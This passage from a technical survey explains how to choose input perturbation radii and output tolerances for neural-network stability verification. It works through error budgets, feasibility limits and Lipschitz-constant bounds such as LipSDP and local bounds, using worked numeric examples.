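| 4 standard deviations | 99.994% | 98.6% | 490 |
| 5 standard deviations | 99.99994% | 99.99% | 4 or 5 |

One can also choose the coverage first and derive the radius from it. To include 99.9% of draws, each of the 216 sensors must stay within the radius with probability 0.999^(1/216), or about 99.9995%, which requires a radius of 4.58 standard deviations.

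If the network is stable over the four-deviation box, only noise outside the box can change its output by more than ε, so this happens in at most 1.4% of draws. The true figure may be much lower, since many draws outside the box also change the output by no more than ε. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) addresses typical noise more directly, with a measure that suggests a high-probability upper bound on the network's mean squared error.

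The five-deviation figures depend heavily on the noise being Gaussian. They assume that each sensor exceeds its limit only about once in 1.7 million readings, and checking a rate that low takes a great deal of data. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, the standard deviation guarantees only that at most 4% of readings lie more than five deviations from the mean.

A Euclidean ball with the same coverage as the four-deviation box has a radius of about 16.3 standard deviations, while the corners of the box are 58.8 standard deviations from its centre. The ball therefore excludes cases where most sensors are near their limits at once, which independent noise almost never produces. But it includes cases where one sensor is off by 16.3 standard deviations and all the others are exact.

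Correlation between the errors changes these figures. If a shared power supply makes all 216 errors identical, they all stay within three standard deviations 99.73% of the time, as a single sensor's error does. With partial correlation, the probability is between 56%, the value for independent errors, and 99.73%. It can't fall below 56% because, by Šidák's inequality, correlated Gaussian errors are at least as likely as independent ones to all stay within these limits.

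But correlation also makes the box a poorer description of the noise. When a shared offset moves all the readings up together, the box still includes zigzag patterns in which neighbouring readings err in opposite directions. A tighter description separates the shared error from the rest:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b + nᵢ,

with one limit for the offset b and a smaller limit for each individual error nᵢ. An engineer can put this into an ordinary verifier by adding a first layer that computes the sum, so that b becomes one more input with its own radius. Cameras pose the same problem. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), noise on individual pixels can model realistic sensor errors but fails to capture changes in brightness, saturation or scale, which affect many pixels together.

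Noise larger than the radius still reaches the network, so the system needs a way to handle it. Following EASA's guidance, Dalla Corte requires a system to recognise inputs from outside the operational design domain and to keep delivering its function, for example through a conventional backup. But this check misses most noise. If the true pressure is 5 bar and the reading is 5.3 bar, the error is six times the radius, but the reading is well inside the operating range. To catch the error, the system would have to compare the reading with a second sensor or with the previous reading.

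Otherwise, the engineer has to count the remaining draws as possible failures in the safety assessment. A radius of four standard deviations, at ten readings per second, gives about 490 possible failures an hour, which would be hard to justify unless a later stage can tolerate isolated errors.

### Attackers and benchmark values

The radius for a deliberate attacker depends on what the attacker can change, such as the pixels under a sticker on a road sign. Sensor noise measurements and coverage percentages do not help set this radius, because an attacker can choose an input that noise would almost never produce. *Threat Models in Neural Network Verification* recommends worst-case assumptions for security-critical systems and specific noise patterns for accidental disturbances, such as variations in medical imaging equipment.

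Many published radii are set by convention rather than from measured noise or an analysis of a particular attacker. For images, the same guide lists 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 as standard values in the maximum norm. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, and 8/255 is a change of eight levels. Using these values makes researchers' results comparable, but the values do not describe any particular camera. If a camera had independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of two levels, 8/255 would be four standard deviations. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values, the noise in every value would stay within that radius in only 82% of draws.

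The difficulty of verification also influences the choice of radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a contest between verification tools, includes an image benchmark with a radius of 1/255. Its designers removed images for which an attack succeeded or a simple method easily gave a proof. In a power-grid benchmark, the designers adjusted both the perturbation and the permitted violation according to whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. They add that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws.

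The networks in *VNN* (2023) have maximum radii of 0.1 for handwritten digits, 0.01 for recordings of brain activity and 0.2 for recordings of heartbeats, chosen according to how robust each network is. This is reasonable for comparing tools or training methods, since a problem that every tool solves, or that none solves, does little to distinguish them. But an engineer who used the radius of 0.01 for a brain monitor would still have to measure the noise of its electrodes to find out whether the guarantee covers that noise.

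## Setting the output tolerance from requirements

The output tolerance, ε, limits how far noise may move a network's output. Engineers usually write system requirements that instead limit the total error, the distance between the output the system acts on and the true value. Setting ε therefore means working out how much of the allowed error can come from noise.

### The error budget

Suppose a network estimates the temperature inside an electric motor from the current and the casing temperature. Suppose also that heat damages the motor above 100 °C, and that the system cuts the power when the estimate reaches 95 °C. If the estimate is never more than 5 °C too low, the power goes off before the damage starts. The limit on the estimate's error therefore comes from the gap between the decision threshold and the point of harm.

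Let x be the true input, x′ the measured input, within δ of x, and g the reference function. The requirement is

‖f(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ R, here with R = 5.

The network is not perfect even on exact inputs. Let e be the largest error it makes on them, so that ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ e. The triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour) then gives

‖f(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε + e.

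The requirement holds if ε ≤ R − e. With e = 2, the tolerance can be as large as 3 °C. This is sufficient but not necessary, because the two errors sometimes cancel. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) splits the error of a camera-based system in the same way, into a part from measurement noise and a part from imperfect learning. (Its ε is the learning error, called e here.)

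Overestimates matter less in this example, since they only cause needless shutdowns. If the motor normally stays below 85 °C, an estimate can be 10 °C too high without harm. In the global form of the condition, however, setting a looser limit on increases in the output than on decreases has no effect. If changing the input from x to x′ raises the output, changing it from x′ to x lowers the output by the same amount. Either could be the true input, so if noise may raise the output by 8 °C but lower it by only 3 °C, the 3 °C limit applies in both directions. The looser limit only helps if the tolerance varies with the temperature.

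### Margins from controllers and safety assessments

When the output feeds a controller, R can be set by analyzing how much error the controller can tolerate. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, did this analysis for a simulated car that follows another one. A network estimates the distance to the car in front from a small camera image, and the true distance must stay between 0.5 and 1.9. The researchers used the controller's formula and the car's dynamics to compute a set of safe states that the car never leaves as long as the estimate is within 0.14 of the true distance.

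| Item | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R, allowed total error | control analysis | 0.14 |
| e, network error | largest error in the dataset | 0.0730 |
| R − e, left for noise | subtraction | 0.0670 |
| ε at δ = 2/255 per pixel value | formal proof | 0.0568 |
| Unused margin | subtraction | 0.0102 |

In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with deliberately perturbed images, the error never exceeded 0.14 at this radius. It sometimes exceeded 0.14 at 5/255, though the car stayed safe, and at 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached unsafe states. The weakest entry in the budget is e, because it is the largest error in a dataset, not a proved bound. An unseen image with an error 14% larger than e would use up the whole margin.

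An engineer can also choose R first and build the controller around it. Model predictive control picks each action by solving an optimisation problem, which is slow, so some engineers train a network to imitate the solver. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the network's error as a disturbance with a bound fixed in advance, and the network must provably stay within that bound. A generous bound can reduce performance because, according to *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), tightening a controller's constraints to absorb network error can make the controller conservative.

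In aviation, R comes from the safety assessment. EASA suggests specifying early the thresholds needed to meet the safety objectives, with margins for poorer performance on unseen data. Dalla Corte proposes that the applicant should use a regulatory limit if there is one, otherwise the tolerance of an equivalent traditional system, and engineering judgement agreed with the agency only if neither is available. One way to exercise that judgement is to divide the largest deviation the system can accept by the largest factor by which later processing amplifies the error. If the system can accept a deviation of 20 units and the amplification factor is at most 4, R is 5 units. Dalla Corte also allows a multiple of the noise in the data, which seems a weaker basis to me because it reflects what a good model could achieve rather than what the system needs.

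The thesis applies the first option to a helicopter landing aid whose network predicts the change in latitude and longitude over the next ten seconds. The required navigation performance for an approach is 0.3 nautical miles. Both outputs can be wrong at once, so Dalla Corte divides this by √2 to get 0.21 and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles. That is 0.0033° of latitude, or 0.0047° of longitude at 45° north, and the thesis applies the stricter figure, 0.0033°, to both outputs.

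This limit looks loose for the task. At the system's operating speeds of 120 to 160 knots, the helicopter covers only 0.33 to 0.44 nautical miles in ten seconds, so the prediction could be wrong by about half the distance flown. A regulation may set an upper limit on R that is much looser than the function requires.

The 0.0033° is also a limit on total error, so it corresponds to R, not ε. If the network's own error were at most 0.0020°, noise could add up to 0.0013°. But the thesis doesn't require such a bound on every input. For a failure with "major" consequences, it lets the error exceed the limit on up to 5% of test samples, less a statistical margin, and on up to 7.5% within any group of difficult conditions. On those samples e is larger than R, so no value of ε can guarantee the requirement.

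The statistical margin also requires a lot of data. The thesis suggests using Hoeffding's inequality. At the thesis's significance level of 0.0001, a margin of one percentage point takes about 49,500 independent samples. Each input covers 12 seconds of flight, so that many non-overlapping windows would need 165 hours of approaches, and even those windows may not be independent.

### The lower limit

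A smaller ε leaves more of the budget unused, which makes it look safer. But the true relation also changes when its input changes, and an accurate network has to follow it. Let ω be the largest change in g between two inputs within δ of each other, and take a pair x and x′ for which g changes by that amount. The network's outputs are each within e of the true values, so they can be closer together than the true values by at most 2e:

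‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≥ ω − 2e.

A network with a tolerance below ω − 2e must therefore be wrong by more than e somewhere. Equivalently, its largest error is at least (ω − ε)/2. If the cliff in the three-unit example is real, because a valve opens there, g changes by 0.525 within a radius of 0.05. A network that met ε = 0.1 would then be wrong by at least 0.2125 at some input near the point where the valve opens. The same formula explains the ISO/IEC advice against using stability properties for chaotic systems.

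*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this limit for networks that reconstruct images from measurements, as in magnetic resonance imaging. A scanner often records far fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so two different images can give almost the same data. In one of the paper's examples, adding a tumour changes the image by 0.4 in the Euclidean norm but changes the measurements by only 0.0056. A network accurate to 0.0056 on both images must therefore change its output by at least 0.389, about 70 times the input change. In the paper's experiments, tiny perturbations made a trained network show a tumour that was absent and remove one that was present. They didn't have this effect on a more stable conventional method, but that method didn't show the real tumour either.

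The problem also arises when there are at least as many measurements as unknowns, as in removing blur. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022), in *To be or not to be stable, that is the question*, derived a bound of the same form for such tasks. They illustrate the trade-off with two extreme cases. Inverting the blur exactly gives a perfect image from noise-free data but can amplify noise enormously. A method that always returns the average image is unaffected by noise but wrong for almost every picture.

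### Testing whether any tolerance works

The tolerance has to satisfy both limits:

ω − 2e ≤ ε ≤ R − e.

Some value of ε does so only if e ≤ R and ω ≤ R + e. For the motor, R = 5 and e = 2, so ω can be at most 7.

| ω (°C) | Smallest possible ε | Largest allowed ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | requirement holds without a stability check |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | feasible |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | feasible, with little room |
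| 8 | 4 | 3 | infeasible |

A better verifier would not remove the infeasible case, because the case is not an artefact of the triangle inequality. If g changes by 8 °C between x and x′, a network accurate to 2 °C gives an output at x′ at least 6 °C from g(x), which breaks the requirement directly.

At the other end of the table, accuracy alone is enough. The output at x′ is within e of g(x′), which is within ω of g(x), so the total error is at most e + ω. This meets the requirement whenever ω is at most 3 °C, if e holds at every input. Whether the network meets the requirement depends on a stability check only when ω is between 3 and 7 °C. With ω = 4, for example, the output of a network accurate to 2 °C could still change by as much as 8 °C within the radius.

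An engineer can run this test before training if a physical model or simulation gives ω. Labelled data can also reveal a problem. If two examples within δ of each other have labels that differ by 8 °C, and both labels are correct, then ω is at least 8 °C.

### When no tolerance works

Better sensors are the most direct remedy, since a smaller δ usually means a smaller ω. If the true temperature rises steadily by 8 °C across the radius, halving the sensor error reduces ω to 4 °C and makes the problem feasible. This fails when g jumps, for instance because a fan switches on at a certain casing temperature. A sensor that reports whether the fan is running is then more useful, because it distinguishes the two cases despite errors in the casing temperature.

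*Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate the value of such a measurement before training anything. It computes the average distance between the true values that could have produced the same reading. No method can have an average error below half that distance. For a hard limit R, the corresponding rule is that if two true temperatures more than 2R apart can produce the same reading, no output is within R of both. The two true inputs can be up to 2δ apart, since the sensor may err in opposite directions.

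A more accurate model helps only in some cases. Reducing e from 2 to 1 °C raises the largest allowed ε from 3 to 4 °C, which helps if the best provable tolerance is 3.5 °C. But if ω = 8 °C, the same reduction also raises the smallest possible ε from 4 to 6 °C, so the gap between the limits grows from 1 to 2 °C. A perfect network would reproduce the full 8 °C change and miss the requirement by 3 °C.

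A less accurate network may meet the requirement. At a single jump of 8 °C, a network that outputs the midpoint is wrong by 4 °C on either side, which is within the 5 °C allowed. Training on noisy readings, with the true temperatures as targets, pushes a network towards this kind of average.

The requirement may also have some slack. Cutting the power at 94 °C instead of 95 °C raises R to 6. A tolerance of exactly 4 °C then satisfies both limits, but there will be more needless shutdowns. If none of these options is acceptable, the engineer can treat the sharp region separately, with a different tolerance or a fallback.

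### Relative and region-dependent tolerances

An absolute tolerance suits a system in which harm begins at a fixed level, like the motor. A relative one suits a quantity whose errors matter in proportion to its size, such as a metered flow of fuel. If the allowed error is a fraction r of the true value, the budget becomes

ε ≤ r·|g(x)| − e,

which leaves nothing for noise once |g(x)| falls to e/r. With r = 5% and e = 2 °C, that happens at 40 °C. At 100 °C the noise may move the output by 3 °C, and at 60 °C by 1 °C. Below 40 °C no tolerance satisfies the budget, and at zero the output would have to be exactly right under every permitted perturbation.

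A relative tolerance also depends on the units. At 100 °C, a 5% tolerance is 5 degrees, but the same temperature is 373 kelvin, and 5% of that is nearly 19 degrees. Relative tolerances therefore only make sense for quantities measured from a natural zero. Near zero, the tolerance is usually given a floor, such as "5% or 3 units, whichever is larger". The floor must be greater than e, or it leaves no room for noise.

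More generally, R can be any function of the true state. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) argues that a single worst-case bound on perception error can be too conservative for analysing a whole system. In its simulations, the error bound grew with the distance between vehicles, and much faster in thicker fog. A single bound would have to cover the largest distance and the thickest fog, and would apply that same tolerance in every state.

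A perception contract makes this idea precise by giving a set of permitted estimates for each true state. The set must contain every estimate the perception system produces in that state, and the controller must keep the system safe given any estimate in the set. The true state is unknown during operation, so Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, work backwards from each estimate to the states that could have produced it and let the controller act on the riskiest one. They tested this on 45 simulated driving scenarios in which a camera-based cruise control had violated its safety limits. The correction kept 33 of them safe, and those runs took 2.8% longer on average. The method learns the sets of possible states from data, and the 12 remaining failures may come from sets that missed the true state.

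A fallback can remove the need for a uniform bound. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023), the system rejects a network's proposed actions when they are unsafe and uses a stored safe plan instead. Safety then does not depend on the network being accurate everywhere, but a poor network would leave the system replaying the safe plan for long periods.

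Dividing the domain into zones takes some care at the borders. Suppose again that the cliff in the three-unit example is a real valve, and that the system can accept a change of 0.525 there but only 0.1 elsewhere. The looser zone then has to cover the whole failure region, from 0.9575 to 1.1425, and not only the cliff itself. With those borders, the network passes at every input. (An Airbus case study, described later, also uses two zones.)

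The borders between regions with different output tolerances should come from the physical system. If an engineer draws them around the inputs where a network fails, the network will always pass, even when the abrupt change in its output is a defect.

### The curve of smallest tolerances

For any function f and radius δ, there is a smallest tolerance that makes the global condition hold. It is the largest output change over all pairs of inputs within δ of each other:

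ω_f(δ) = sup ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, over x, x′ in D with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ.

The supremum (sup) is the maximum when there is one. The function ω_f is called the modulus of continuity. A network is globally stable with a given δ and ε exactly when ε is at least ω_f(δ), so a plot of ω_f shows whether a chosen pair is realistic.

For the three-unit network, the curve is 10.5δ up to δ = 0.1, which is the width of the cliff, and 1 + 0.5δ after that. The pair used so far, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, is well below the curve.

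| δ | Smallest ε for the network | Smallest ε for g(x) = 0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0095 | 0.09975 | 0.00475 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

To reach the curve, the engineer would need either a sensor about five times better or a tolerance about five times looser. Which of these to pursue, if either, depends on the corresponding curve for g. If the true relation is 0.5x, a tolerance of 0.1 is easily achievable at this radius and the problem lies in the network. If the valve is real, the curve for g is the same as the network's, and an accurate model could not realistically meet the chosen pair. The curves for g and the network differ by at most 2e at any radius, by the argument that gave the lower limit.

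The curve can be read in either direction. As MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* points out, a requirement may fix the largest output change for a given input change, or the reverse. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) gives a formula for the reverse direction at a single input, for a network whose output is averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

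δ ≤ σ·√(ln(1 + ε²/C)),

where C bounds the variance of the output under that noise. If C = 1 and ε = 3, the tolerance holds for every perturbation up to about 1.5σ in the Euclidean norm.

Computing the exact curve is practical only for very small networks, but upper and lower bounds can be enough to judge a requirement. For a digit classifier with about 1,400 hidden units and δ = 2/255, Wang and colleagues found perturbations that changed one output score by 0.347 and proved that none could change it by more than 0.578. The network therefore fails a tolerance of 0.3 for that score and meets one of 0.6, but whether it meets one of 0.45 remains unknown.

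Levene and Harris plot their mean-squared-error measure as a related "robustness curve". It takes much less computation to produce because it requires only the network's outputs, but an average can hide large changes in output. When every input of the three-unit network rises by 0.05, the output changes by 0.03 on average, less than a third of the tolerance, but the largest change is 0.525.

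## Guarantees from Lipschitz constants and why global ones are conservative

The curve of smallest tolerances is hard to compute, but a straight line from the origin can bound it from above. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the slope of the lowest line that does so. Equivalently, it is the smallest number for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′ in D.

For the three-unit network, L is the steepest slope, 10.5.

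### The guarantee

If Lδ ≤ ε, the network is globally stable. The proof takes one line. For any two inputs within δ of each other,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ ≤ Lδ ≤ ε.

The argument also works with any K larger than L, so an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is enough. The certified radius is then ε/K at every input in the domain, tested or not.

The inequality Lδ ≤ ε is sufficient for stability but not necessary. With δ = 0.5, the example network's output moves by at most 1.25, but Lδ is 5.25 because the bound allows for the slope of 10.5 to continue over the whole radius. That slope lasts for only 0.1 of the input range. The staircase function from the first section, which jumps by 0.05 at every whole number, is stable with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 but has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, Szegedy and co-authors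 warned that a large bound does not show that a network lacks robustness, although a small one guarantees it.

For a classifier, the margin takes the place of the tolerance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a controlled constant, give the certified radius in the Euclidean norm as

margin / (√2·L).

The √2 appears because an input change of size r moves the list of scores by at most Lr in the Euclidean norm, and the gap between two scores closes fastest when the higher one falls by Lr/√2 and the lower one rises by the same amount. In the maximum norm, each score can move by the full Lr, so the divisor becomes 2L, which matches the half-margin rule from the first section. The network already computes the margin when it chooses a label, so once L is known, the certificate takes almost no extra computation. The certificate applies whether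 or not the label is correct.

### Bounding the constant

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of any piece. The example network has three pieces, which are easy to list. But each hidden unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units, like those in ACAS Xu, can have up to 2³⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns never occur, but finding the exact constant is still NP-hard, which makes an efficient general method unlikely. Engineers therefore compute upper bounds.

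The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. A layer's weights stretch a change in its input by at most their spectral norm (the largest singular value of the weight matrix), and ReLU never moves two values further apart. In the example network, the input weights (1, 1, 1) have a norm of √3, or 1.73, and the output weights (0.5, 10, −10) have a norm of 14.15. The product is 24.5, so the certified radius for ε = 0.1 is 0.1/24.5, or 0.0041.

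This product is more than twice the true constant because it combines the worst cases of both layers, which cannot occur together. The output layer amplifies a change most when the second unit rises and the third falls, but neither unit ever falls as x rises. The overestimate can compound in deeper networks. If each of ten layers contributed a factor of 1.5, the product would be about 58 times too large.

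The product also depends on how the network is parameterized. Replacing 0.5·ReLU(x) with 0.005·ReLU(100x) leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to about 1,414. The best rescaling of the units lowers the product to 20.5, which is still nearly twice the true constant.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained tighter bounds with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. Their method, LipSDP, uses the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and by no more. Suppose x rises by d in the example network, and the outputs of the three units rise by s₁, s₂ and s₃. Each sᵢ lies between 0 and d, so sᵢ(d − sᵢ) is never negative. The following inequality holds for all values of s₁, s₂ and s₃:

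(0.5s₁ + 10s₂ − 10s₃)² + 10.5·s₁(d − s₁) + 210·s₂(d − s₂) + 210·s₃(d − s₃) ≤ 110.25·d².

The first term is the square of the output change. The other terms on the left are not negative, so dropping them shows that the output changes by at most √110.25·d, or 10.5d. The solver finds the multipliers (here 10.5, 210 and 210) that make the number on the right as small as possible. In this case, the resulting bound equals the true Lipschitz constant.

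LipSDP does not always do so, because it ignores the biases, which determine where each unit switches on. If the third unit switched on at x = 1 instead of 1.1, it would cancel the second unit completely and the function would be 0.5x. The true constant would fall to 0.5, but LipSDP would still give 10.5.

The version above, LipSDP-Neuron, has one multiplier per unit. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which takes less computation, and gives a bound of about 12.5 for the example network. A third version, LipSDP-Network, is not valid, although Fazlyab and colleagues present it as the most accurate. It adds constraints on pairs of units, which imply that if two units' inputs change equally, their outputs must too. This fails in the example network, where the inputs of the second and third units both rise by 0.1 between x = 1 and x = 1.1, but only the second unit's output changes. For this network,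 LipSDP-Network would give a "bound" as close to 0.5 as desired, and so a false guarantee near the cliff.

The valid versions may also be less tight than reported. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that their bounds for digit classifiers were almost equal to the true Lipschitz constants because the bounds were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower limit on the true constant. But this norm can exceed the true constant of a ReLU network. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but both the norm and the LipSDP-Neuron bound are 2.

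The running time of LipSDP-Neuron rises steeply with the width of the network. On a nine-core computer, it took 5 seconds for a layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. It also took about 12 minutes for 50,000 units in 500 layers, but only because the researchers split the network into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds. This brings back some of the looseness that comes from multiplying the bounds of individual layers.

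| Constant used for the example network | Value | Certified radius for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 24.5 | 0.0041 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 12.5 | 0.0080 |
| LipSDP-Neuron, equal to the true global constant | 10.5 | 0.0095 |
| Slope on most of the domain | 0.5 | 0.2, far enough from the cliff |

Better computation can lower the bound to 10.5 but no further. The remaining factor of 21 comes from using one Lipschitz constant for the whole domain.

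### What a steep rise costs

Suppose the output rises by h over a width w somewhere in the domain. The two ends of the rise already show that L ≥ h/w, so no certificate from a global constant can have a radius larger than

εw/h.

This limit applies at every input, however far from the rise. The table shows what happens as the rise in the example network gets narrower but still adds one unit to the output.

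| Width of the cliff | Global constant | Certified radius for ε = 0.1 | Share of the domain that fails with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 0.0095 | 1.85% |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 0.0010 | 1.09% |
| 0.001 | 1,000.5 | 0.0001 | 1.01% |

As the cliff narrows, the radius certified by the global constant shrinks towards zero, even though a smaller share of inputs lies near the cliff and fails the local check. The global constant depends on the steepest slope, not on how much of the domain that slope affects.

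The certified radius of 0.0095 is exact for global stability, because at any larger radius some pair of inputs on the cliff has outputs that differ by more than the tolerance. It can be conservative for a particular input. At x = 5, the output stays within the tolerance for input changes up to 0.2, more than twenty times the certified radius.

The layer product and LipSDP bound the slope over all real-valued inputs, not only those in D, so a steep region that the system cannot reach can still raise the bound. In a network with pressure and temperature inputs, for example, a steep response to a combination that never occurs in operation would reduce the certified radius everywhere else.

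### Changing norms

Most methods bound the constant in the Euclidean norm, while a noise budget usually leads to a box. If each of n inputs can move by δ, the Euclidean size of the change can reach √n·δ, so the guarantee becomes

√n·Lδ ≤ ε.

For an image of 784 pixels, this divides the certified radius by 28. How much of that reduction is unnecessary depends on the function. If the output is the sum of all n inputs, its Euclidean constant is √n and it can change by nδ, so the converted bound is exact. If the output is one of the inputs, it changes by at most δ, and the converted bound is too large by a factor of √n.

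Working in the maximum norm from the start avoids converting between norms but may not help much. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, found that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound in that norm.

### Constants over a ball

Local stability at x₀ concerns only inputs in the ball of radius δ around x₀, so a Lipschitz constant that holds for pairs of inputs in that ball is enough for the proof, even if the network is steeper elsewhere.

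This local constant depends on the radius, since a larger ball may include steeper regions. The certified radius is the largest δ for which δ times the local constant for that δ is at most ε. In the example network at x = 0.98, the local constant is 0.5 up to δ = 0.02, where the ball touches the cliff. For any larger ball the constant is 10.5, and the product exceeds ε = 0.1. The certified radius is therefore 0.02.

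| Input x | Layer product | True global constant | Exact local constant | Largest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0041 | 0.0095 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.98 | 0.0041 | 0.0095 | 0.02 | 0.0286 |
| 1.05 | 0.0041 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |

All entries are radii for ε = 0.1. The row for 0.98 shows that even an exact local constant can be conservative, because it applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole radius. But the radius of 0.2 holds for every x up to 0.8 and from 1.3 upwards, which together make up 95% of the domain.

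Exact local Lipschitz constants are in general no easier to compute than global ones. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, describe the problem as NP-complete, though they consider global bounds typically too loose to capture meaningful behaviour. The practical question is therefore how much tighter a local upper bound is than a global one.

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) adapts LipSDP to a region. The method first bounds the input that each unit can receive there. A unit's slope is 1 if it stays on throughout the region and 0 if it stays off. The method allows the looser range from 0 to 1 only for units that might switch. At x = 5 in the example network, all three units stay on, so the method gives exactly 0.5.

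They compared the two kinds of bound on a ReLU network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 units, and 10 outputs, and they had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. For one image, the margin divided by √2 was 11.1427. With the factor √784 for the change of norm, the certified radius is the δ that solves

28·L·δ = 11.1427.

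| | Constant | Certified radius per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.3764 | 0.0277 |
| Local | 6.7529 | 0.05892 |

The global radius is 53% smaller. Only the local radius exceeds the 0.05 for which they had trained the network.

Similar semidefinite programs produced both constants, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it covers only one image and one network, so it does not establish a typical gain. Training for robustness probably kept the global constant low, and the gain on an ordinary network could be much larger. The conversion between norms may have weakened the guarantee more than the choice of a global constant did. It contributes a factor of 28 to both calculations, although the actual loss on this network could be anywhere from none to the full factor.

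A local bound helps less as the region grows. Hashemi and colleagues found that, in random networks, the local bound approached the global one as they enlarged the input set. Noisier sensors require a larger region, so a system with noisy sensors gains less from local constants than one with precise sensors.

### Training with local bounds

In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a faster local bound that can be computed at every training step. They find the units whose outputs cannot change within the ball, delete the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices, and multiply the norms of the remaining matrices. Deleting a row or column never increases a matrix's spectral norm, so the bound is never looser than the ordinary product of layer norms.

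The improvement depends on which units are constant. At x = 0.5 in the example network, the second and third units are off, and deleting them gives the exact slope of 0.5. At x = 5, all three units are on and vary with x, so the method deletes nothing and the bound remains 24.5. The local version of LipSDP gives 0.5 there because it accounts for the cancellation between the second and third units.

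Huang and colleagues gave each ReLU an upper limit that the network learns during training. A unit above its limit is constant, so the method can delete it as well. The example network then needs only two units, because one that starts rising at x = 1 and stops at x = 1.1 produces the whole cliff. At x = 5 that unit is constant, and the bound falls to 0.5 although the function hasn't changed.

The group tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A perturbation within this radius can change a single value by up to 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values in an image by about 0.65 of a level each. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose certificate covers this radius.

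| Network with six convolutional and two dense layers | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.5% | 0% |
| Earlier method (BCP), ReLU | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| BCP with the local bound in training, ReLU | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| BCP with the local bound in training, MaxMin | 77.4% | 60.7% |

MaxMin units output the larger and the smaller of two values, so they lose less information than ReLU. Applying the new bound to a network already trained with BCP raised its certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the network to suit the bound.

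In the ReLU network with 54.3% certified accuracy, the global bound alone still certified 51.0% of the test images. Another 35.2% were already misclassified under attack, so only the remaining 13.8% needed a local calculation, which certified a further 3.3% of all test images.

### The case for a global constant

Leino and colleagues argue that a global constant need not be a handicap if the network can adapt to it. They prove this for classifiers that label inputs by the sign of a score. If local constants certify such a classifier's labels with radius δ at every point of a finite set, then another classifier gives those points the same labels and has a global constant that certifies them all with the same radius.

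The proof begins with the distance between points. If two points of S have different labels, they must be more than 2δ apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie in both balls and need both labels. It is then enough to build a score that rises steadily across the gap. One such score, slightly simpler than the construction in the paper, is

g(x) = ½·(distance to the nearest negative point − distance to the nearest positive point).

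Moving x by r changes each distance by at most r, so g has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At a positive point the second distance is zero and the first is more than 2δ, so g is greater than δ. Moving x by at most δ therefore cannot make g negative. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the negative points.

Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find such a network, and that a computed bound may be too loose even if the true constant is small enough. Their GloRo Nets have an extra output for "cannot certify". Its score is the highest that any rival label could reach within the radius, according to the global bound. The extra label is never the correct answer in training, so training discourages unnecessary steepness.

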